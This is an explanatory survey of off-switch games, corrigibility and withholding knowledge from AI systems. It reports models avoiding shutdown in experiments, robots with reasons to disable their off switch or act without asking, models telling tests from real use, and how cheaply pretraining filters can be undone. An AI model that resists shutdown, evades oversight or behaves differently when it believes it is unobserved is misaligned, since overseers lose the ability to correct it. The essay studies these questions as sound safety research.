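Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the game. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth

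0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Now suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but it gains much less by asking.

We can work out the gain for any range from −a to b, where b is at least as large as a. Alice approves with probability b/(a + b), and the booking is then worth b/2 on average, so asking is worth b²/(2(a + b)). Booking without asking is worth (b − a)/2, which is the same as (b² − a²)/(2(a + b)). The advantage of asking is the difference between them:

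a² / (2(a + b))

This gives 8 for the first range and 0.5 for the second. As a falls to zero, Rob becomes sure that Alice will like the hotel, and the advantage of asking falls quickly to zero because it depends on the square of a. If the range runs from −1 to 99, asking gains Rob only 0.005. The advantage is never negative, but when it is this small, almost any drawback could outweigh it. If asking interrupted Alice's work and made her worse off by 1, Rob should ask for the first range but not the second.

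### People who give the wrong answer

People sometimes make mistakes about what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think the car shouldn't offer such a young passenger a way to turn it off. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that the advantage of deferring is

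σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the act rises with U, and c is the probability that she will overrule the robot's best guess. The toddler's choices depend little on how well the car is driving, so s is small. The car is fairly sure what to do, so σ is also small.

Neth shows how few mistakes it takes. Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and that Rob has the more confident beliefs, from −10 to 90. Asking is then worth

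0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Suppose Rob thinks a booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking is worth less than that if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, in which case Rob should book without asking. For a range from −a to b, the limit on her error rate is a²/(a² + b²). Rob can tolerate an error rate of about 31 per cent if the range runs from −40 to 60, but only about 1 in 10,000 if it runs from −1 to 99. However rarely Alice makes mistakes, Rob could be confident enough not to ask. She might mumble, lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

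Rob still satisfies Good's theorem in this example, because deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. Rob loses nothing by listening to her answer as long as it can ignore what she says. If Alice's error rate is 2 per cent, Rob still thinks there is about a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel after she says no. She would gain much more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, so Rob books it anyway.

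Alice might be right to want a robot that doesn't always follow her instructions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions. Neth replies that this is reassuring only if the robot starts with sensible probabilities. Making the robot uncertain about people's preferences was supposed to save designers from having to specify those preferences correctly, but specifying the right probabilities for them is presumably just as hard. With the wrong probabilities, Rob might be almost certain that people would accept a permanently orange sky as a side effect of stopping climate change. This objection seems serious because a robot that defers only when it has the right probabilities won't defer in the cases where people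 most need it to.

### Whether the robot would want to learn

Neth also objects that Rob might not value learning at all. Good's theorem can fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, have imprecise probabilities or doubt that they will update correctly. Designers might want Rob to be cautious, as many people are. Rob would also have reason to doubt its own updating, because conditionalization can require enormous computation. Computer scientists have proved that it is at least as hard as problems like finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

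This objection doesn't apply to the simplest version of the game. If Alice never makes mistakes and her decision takes effect automatically, asking her is at least as good as either booking or doing nothing, whatever the hotel is worth to her. So a cautious Rob should ask, just as the cautious woman with the lottery ticket should want to know its exact number. How well Rob updates doesn't matter either, because Rob has nothing left to decide once Alice answers. The objection matters when Rob still has to decide after hearing her answer, perhaps because she hasn't seen the hotel either. Neth notes that misleading answers are a problem for the automatic version, and that aversion to information is a problem for the version where Rob decides.

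### Fully updated deference

Rob defers because it is uncertain what Alice wants, but it also has a reason to end that uncertainty, since knowing more would help it serve her. It can learn from her answers and her old hotel reviews. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that a robot that knows what its act is worth to the human no longer has an incentive to defer. This is the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley.

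The problem can arise before Rob has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. Suppose there are two hotels, each equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, and her diary would tell Rob exactly how much she would like each of them. If Rob proposes one hotel and she switches it off when she dislikes that one, it can expect 18. If it reads the diary and then books the better hotel, or neither if she would dislike both, it can expect

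E[max(U₁, U₂, 0)] = 28.8

If Alice reaches for the switch before Rob has opened the diary, Rob stands to lose 28.8. Rob has a reason to let her use the switch only if it takes her action as evidence that it would choose badly even after reading the diary.

If Rob ended up knowing what Alice really wants, it would do her little harm, because it would book only hotels she liked. The danger is that Rob's designers have given it a bad way of learning about her. Suppose it assumes that people most want whatever they do most often. Alice stays up until two every night looking at her phone, so Rob books a noisy hotel with excellent wifi. When she objects, Rob treats her objection as one more observation, which counts for little against hundreds of nights. In a more extreme example from the blog post, an AI system plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure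 only which colour that is.

Designers could try to keep Rob uncertain about Alice's preferences. But if Rob could learn nothing about them from what she did, it would also learn nothing from her reaching for the switch. Designers could instead hide the diary and the reviews, or make Rob treat them as less reliable than they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of extra uncertainty gives a robot more reason to wait but reduces what it can do for its owner, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more options. In the two-hotel example, a Rob that can't read the diary and can propose only one of the hotels gives Alice 10.8 less on average.

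### When the robot knows things the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a woman asks an AI system to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI system writes either old-style or new-style code, and only it knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code for each.

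| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI system always asks, she can't tell which code it has written. She will refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Together they can expect 1. They do better if the AI system runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. Its question then tells her which code it has, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0, and they can expect

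¼ × 3 − ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 1.75

The AI system and the woman want the same thing and she reasons perfectly, but in the best arrangement it sometimes acts without giving her a chance to stop it.

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system can always defer if it has no useful information that the human lacks, and that it never needs to defer if the human has none that it lacks. An agent with total information therefore never needs to defer, because it already knows everything the human knows, including what the human wants. Between these extremes, giving the AI system less information or the human more makes the system defer less in some games. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI system always asks before running code if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the system runs one kind of code without asking,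 and their expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Letting the two communicate can also reduce deference. Suppose Alice knows whether tomorrow's meeting is in the north of the city, in the south or online, and Rob knows which one of three hotels has a room. All nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Central hotel | North hotel | South hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in the north | 4 | 10 | −6 |
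| Meeting in the south | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| Meeting online | −3 | −12 | −12 |

If Rob can ask only "Shall I book?", its best policy is always to ask. Alice says yes unless the meeting is online, and they can expect 16/9. If Rob must instead label each question "north" or "south", it can use the labels to tell her about those two hotels, and she will approve only the one near her meeting. But it has no label for the central hotel, so it does best to book that one without asking. They can then expect 25/9, although Rob defers less. If it also had a label for the central hotel, it could ask every time and they could expect 28/9.

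When both sides play these games as well as possible, more information or communication never lowers their expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that it could still matter if the AI system asks less often, because the payoffs may not represent everything the human cares about. People want an off switch partly because they might have described their own goals badly.

Payoffs can fall if the human doesn't consider why the AI system is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket. A fast grasp would probably bring down the stack and be worth −840 on average. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, and a safe grasp is worth 430, so she values the grasp at

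0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

If the robot asked, she would tell it to go ahead, and asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask. If they both understood that it asks only when it has found a problem, she would stop it when it asked. Removing the robot's sensors wouldn't help, because it would then reach for the shelf without knowing about the bracket.

### Uncertainty about goals and ignorance of the world

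In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) distinguish making an AI system uncertain about its goal from keeping it unaware that it can be shut down. A robot that doesn't know it has an off switch won't try to disable it, but it has no reason to leave the switch alone if it finds out.

A robot can sometimes have a reason to defer because it is ignorant of facts other than a person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even if a robot knew exactly what a person valued, she might know something that would make its plan disastrous. If Rob the robot knows that Alice hates noise, but only Alice knows that the hotel it plans to book is next to a nightclub, Rob should ask her first. The mathematics is the same as when Rob is unsure of her preferences, because it is still uncertain what the booking is worth to her. Rob no longer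 needs to ask once it has seen the nightclub on a map.

Rob also has this reason to defer only because it is trying to please Alice. A robot that wanted only its commission would have no reason to let her cancel the booking, even if it knew less about the hotel than Rob does. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting an AI system to aim at a person's utility is a difficult open problem.

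Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that when people have limited rationality, an AI system that maximises a person's utility will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about that utility. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system instead learns from its rewards to defer, without any built-in uncertainty about what people want.

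In some experiments, giving language models more information made them less likely to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three models and found that the resistance disappeared when they explained to the model how to shut down or told it that a more capable system would replace it. These experiments used harmless tasks and models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about more capable systems, but they suggest that some of the resistance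 came from not knowing what people wanted.

In the original hotel example, Alice can expect 18 whether Rob asks her or already knows her preferences perfectly, because a Rob that knows them will book the hotel in exactly the cases where she would have approved. So if Rob aims at what she wants, its uncertainty doesn't benefit her. The uncertainty protects her only if the designers made a mistake about Rob's goal and Rob is uncertain about the part they got wrong. For example, an AI system that was unsure only about people's favourite colour would ask them about the colour and still make the paperclips.

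## Withholding knowledge from AI systems

An AI system that is unsure what people want could still know everything else, including things that would help someone start an epidemic. Developers can also deliberately limit what a system knows or can find out, an approach called bounded information. They might withhold knowledge of a dangerous subject, private data about individuals, or facts about the system's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it.

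These limits mostly benefit people other than the system. A chatbot trained on text containing a woman's home address might repeat it to a stranger. Leaving the address out of the training text protects her, and other users lose almost nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer removed sensitive personal information from all the text used in the first stage of training, and deleted duplicate passages to make the model less likely to memorise them.

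A filter can also benefit whoever runs it while harming everyone else. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods let people suppress information they dislike. A government that removed reports of a famine from a public collection of text could affect every model trained on it, without the models' developers knowing.

### Filtering a subject out of the training text

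A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers can later train it to refuse dangerous questions, but this leaves the knowledge in place. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it and usually undo the refusals with a little more training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of models from the start by filtering their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text). A program first searched each document for technical terms connected with dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The other filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final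 phase it passed suspicious documents to a second program, which judged their content and kept about half. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless but related to dangerous knowledge. Such tests can mislead, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original questions. The researchers therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the models judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model. They also remained resistant to as many as 10,000 steps of further training on relevant biology, over ten times more than safeguards added after pretraining could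 withstand.

But the filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool might recover much of what its developers had left out. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, stopped the models from using the passage. No combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

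This weakness matters less if a person could have found the passage with the same search tool. It could even be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. The company could store the dangerous documents in a separate library and open it only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.

### What later experiments added

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, and removing words and phrases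 harmed the models' general knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

Filtering is a weaker defence against someone determined to put the knowledge back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. This made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and left their predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, for at most about $80 for the largest model.

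Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable training text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Obtaining that text may be harder, since the creators of the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who have a computer but little expertise, and much less useful against a well-funded laboratory.

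The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data limits harmful capabilities more effectively when it covers a broad area of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can learn precise scientific facts only from the few documents that contain them, whereas it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

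Even a broad subject is hard to remove from an AI system's training text without losing harmless knowledge too. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. Removing the dangerous sentences would mostly hurt people with good reasons to ask, such as a doctor treating an infection. The paper proposes leaving those sentences in the training text with a special marker in front of them.

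### Limiting knowledge or limiting intelligence

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that withholding knowledge is a better safeguard than making systems less intelligent. He defines a system's knowledge as the relevant claims it can read with its initial access, before it runs experiments or gains new permissions. Its control is the set of actions it can carry out. One system is more intelligent than another if, given the same knowledge and computing power, more of its hypotheses turn out to be right, with extra credit for ranking the right ones first.

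On this view, intelligence achieves little without knowledge and control. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that led to it. But someone with a good recipe and a kitchen can bake a cake without much intelligence.

Luuk also tried to calculate how much faster a more intelligent system could make discoveries. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

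β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 then succeeds with probability 0.91, and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.19, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the simulations, the more intelligent agent was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

Even an agent that chose perfectly (β = 1) needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4 when each test took 100 times as long, as a laboratory experiment might compared with a test on a computer. Compulsory authorisation delays also reduced the advantage of intelligence in the digital setting, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

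The ceiling depends on the assumption that intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next. A better scientist might also design one experiment that settles ten questions. The simulations provide stronger evidence for slow tests and authorisation than for withholding knowledge. With quick digital tests, the perfect chooser started with a tenth of the knowledge and finished in 9.4 units of time, while an agent with β = 0.9 started with 70 per cent and took 12 or 13. These scenarios differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that the missing knowledge caused a long delay.

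Luuk says the simulations illustrate his argument and do not model real AI systems. They leave out competition between developers, the way discoveries build on earlier ones, and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. He accepts that experiments can be very fast in purely digital areas, where his case is weakest. He also reports that lowering intelligence delayed progress in every scenario, but argues that nobody could reduce a system's intelligence in time if it were improving itself very quickly. If it were improving slowly, he says, limits on knowledge and control would have time to work.

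Luuk discusses an older objection from Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 used the word "stunting" for limits on a system's intellectual faculties or information. Bostrom observed that limiting a system's faculties would make it less useful, and that if it were severely stunted, someone else's system would cause the danger instead. Luuk uses this point against limits on intelligence, but it also counts against limits on knowledge, because a system that has read no virology cannot help design a vaccine, however intelligent it is.

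Bostrom also thought that a superintelligent system might work out a lot from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. This is a good reply about unsettled questions in physics, but it is less reassuring about a secret that a careful reader could piece together from published facts.

### How a language model comes to use "I"

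Situational awareness is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or deployed. A system does not automatically gain this knowledge from broad training. It could read every article about chatbots and still not know that it is one, just as each of Lewis's two gods knew all about both mountains but not which one he lived on.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) applies Perry's point about the shopper to language models. She examined small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, at many stages of training. One, Pythia-410M, had learned from text collected before chatbot conversations were common online. Only 62 of 42,500 samples of its writing contained a sentence in which the speaker claimed to be an AI, and Šekrst judged all of these accidental.

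A newer model, OLMo 2, was trained on much more text about chatbots. Before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, it mentioned an AI in the third person in 29 per cent of samples. It wrote as an AI in the first person far less often, and 74 per cent of those cases came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. It had learned how chatbots talk about themselves without identifying as one. After assistant training, the ratio of first-person to third-person mentions was about thirty times higher.

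Even then, its use of "I" was inconsistent. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but when prompted to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. Larger models with more assistant training might be more consistent.

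Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether 25 open-weight models had the more basic ability to recognise their own messages. They put the same text into a conversation as the model's own earlier message, as a message from the user, or as background instructions. In 13 models, the internal processing was clearly different when the text appeared as the model's own message. Seven models, all among these 13, could also correctly say that the message was theirs. When the researchers removed this internal difference in six of these seven, the models stopped recognising their own messages.

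This ability was almost unrelated to how much science the models knew, with a correlation of 0.07 among the 16 models that had published scores on a test of graduate-level science. It is a modest kind of self-location, since the model only has to track whom each message is attributed to and need not have written the text itself. But Li and colleagues note that a model that confuses the sources of text may follow instructions hidden in a document as if its user had given them, so neither the system nor its user benefits from this kind of ignorance.

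### Hiding a test

People benefit more clearly when a system doesn't know they are testing it. A restaurant inspector who arrives unannounced finds out how clean the kitchen usually is. The surprise benefits the customers but not the restaurant. If the staff always kept the kitchen equally clean, the inspector could announce her visits and learn just as much.

Withholding this fact may become harder as systems get better at reasoning. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) describe five levels of situational awareness in *The Reasoning Trap*. At the first level, a system can identify itself as an AI, and at the second it can tell a test from ordinary use. At the third it can understand how its developers trained it, at the fourth it can consider how its answers will affect its own future, and at the fifth it can predict its own behaviour. Citing work from 2024, they report that leading models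 already identified themselves reliably and were beginning to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that the rules of logic are the same for every subject. A system that can infer a disease from its symptoms can also infer from a conversation's style that the conversation is probably a test. They conclude that nobody can improve a system's general reasoning and guarantee that it won't reason better about itself.

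The argument is plausible, but it is presented without experiments and depends on the system having some facts about itself to start from. Developers could try to withhold those facts, for instance by removing descriptions of AI tests from the training text and making tests look like ordinary use. But a system with broad knowledge might need only a small clue, just as the god on the coldest mountain could work out where he was from a bitter wind.

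### Advice that both sides can hear

Knowing some facts about its circumstances would help a system protect people. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked a chatbot for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said they expected a coworker to do this to them and wanted to be prepared, it described what the coworker might do. Someone with bad intentions could make the same claim to get this information.

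Researchers studied games in which an attacker gains exactly what a defender loses, to find out whether a cleverer answer could help only the sincere user. Suppose a guard can watch the front or the back of a building, and a burglar can try either door. The table gives the guard's payoff.

| | Burglar tries the front | Burglar tries the back |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches the front | 0 | −3 |
| Guard watches the back | −1 | 0 |

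The guard's best strategy is to watch the front a quarter of the time, chosen at random, which limits her average loss to 3/4. The burglar's best strategy is to try the front with the probability q that makes both of the guard's options equally bad for her:

3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4

Anyone could solve a game between a guard and a burglar with only a few doors. With thousands of doors, the hard part is finding out which ones are worth watching or trying. If an AI system tells the guard her best strategy and the burglar overhears, he learns which doors matter and only has to solve a set of simple equations.

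Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The system is maximally helpful, so its advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- It is less than maximally harmful, so in at least one game the attacker cannot work out his.
- It has no situational awareness, which here means that it cannot tell who is asking, and both sides can get and understand the same advice.

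The proof assumes that the attacker can solve the simple equations and any problem the defender can solve. It covers almost all games of this kind, leaving out only some with special coincidences in the payoffs. The trade-off is interesting only if the attacker could not have found his strategy without the advice. That requires some problems to be harder than solving such equations. Computer scientists believe this is true but have not proved it.

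The result concerns knowing who is asking, so it gives no reason to tell a system when it is being tested. It also sets a high standard for helpfulness, requiring advice that gives the defender her best strategy in every game. A system could stay silent in the most dangerous games and help in the rest, but in any game where it gave the defender her best strategy, it would also help the attacker find his.

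A system that could identify the defender could avoid the trade-off by advising only her. Developers could check users' identities, or have the system ask questions that a sincere person could answer more easily than an attacker. An attacker could lie, but that might take effort. The system could also encrypt its advice so that only the defender could read it.

Knowing who is asking can matter just as much when the advice consists of facts. Two people are looking for treasure, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Each searches one place, and they share the treasure if they choose the same one. With no advice, each can expect half of it. If an AI system tells only the defender where it is, she can expect

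½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

If it tells both of them, they are back to half each. In some other games, it can help the defender by publicly revealing only the facts that are useful to her.

An AI system's own knowledge can also harm those it wants to help. Suppose a company's security is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell makes a minor attack, which leaves the company with a payoff of 2. Now suppose an AI system that wants to help the company learns how strong the security is and can prove it publicly. If security is strong, the system says so, the attacker stays away, and the company gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, which leaves the company with −10. The company's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

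The company would do better if the system didn't know how strong the company's security was. A commitment would work equally well, as with the drivers and bakers who faced well-informed rivals. If the system could bind itself never to reveal the answer, the attacker would learn nothing from its silence.

### Uninformed and misinformed systems

Developers could go further and teach a system falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having another model rewrite their dangerous-biology documents in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with drastically changed content. Adding these documents to the training text gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, but were too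 inconsistent with one another to produce firm false beliefs.

If the method worked better, it could endanger ordinary users. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products. A wrong answer does 100 units of harm, and looking up the right one takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If the system correctly estimates that its answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right, checking would prevent an expected 50 units of harm, so it should check. If its developers have made it 99.9 per cent sure of a falsehood, it will estimate that checking would prevent only 0.1 units, so it will give the wrong answer without checking.

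Uninformed systems can mislead people too. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false medical answers, such as the claim that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, but the researchers could train the models to decline instead. After the same training, models that had never seen the medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so it might be hard to teach them to discuss one and decline the rest.

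Deceiving a system about its own situation also makes it harder for developers to communicate with it. If they write "this is not a test" in every test as well as in every real conversation, the system can't use the sentence to distinguish the two. Developers then can't rely on the sentence in a real emergency, and a system that discovers the deception has a reason to doubt their other assurances.

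They could instead tell the system truthfully that some conversations are tests, without saying which. Suppose a system would gain G by misbehaving in a real conversation and lose L by misbehaving in a test, and that a fraction t of conversations are tests. If it can't tell them apart, it does better to behave well whenever

tL > (1 − t)G

If one conversation in ten is a test, the system is deterred only if it loses more than nine times as much by misbehaving in a test as it gains by misbehaving in a real conversation. The developers would need realistic tests and a penalty that mattered to the system, but they would not have to lie to it.
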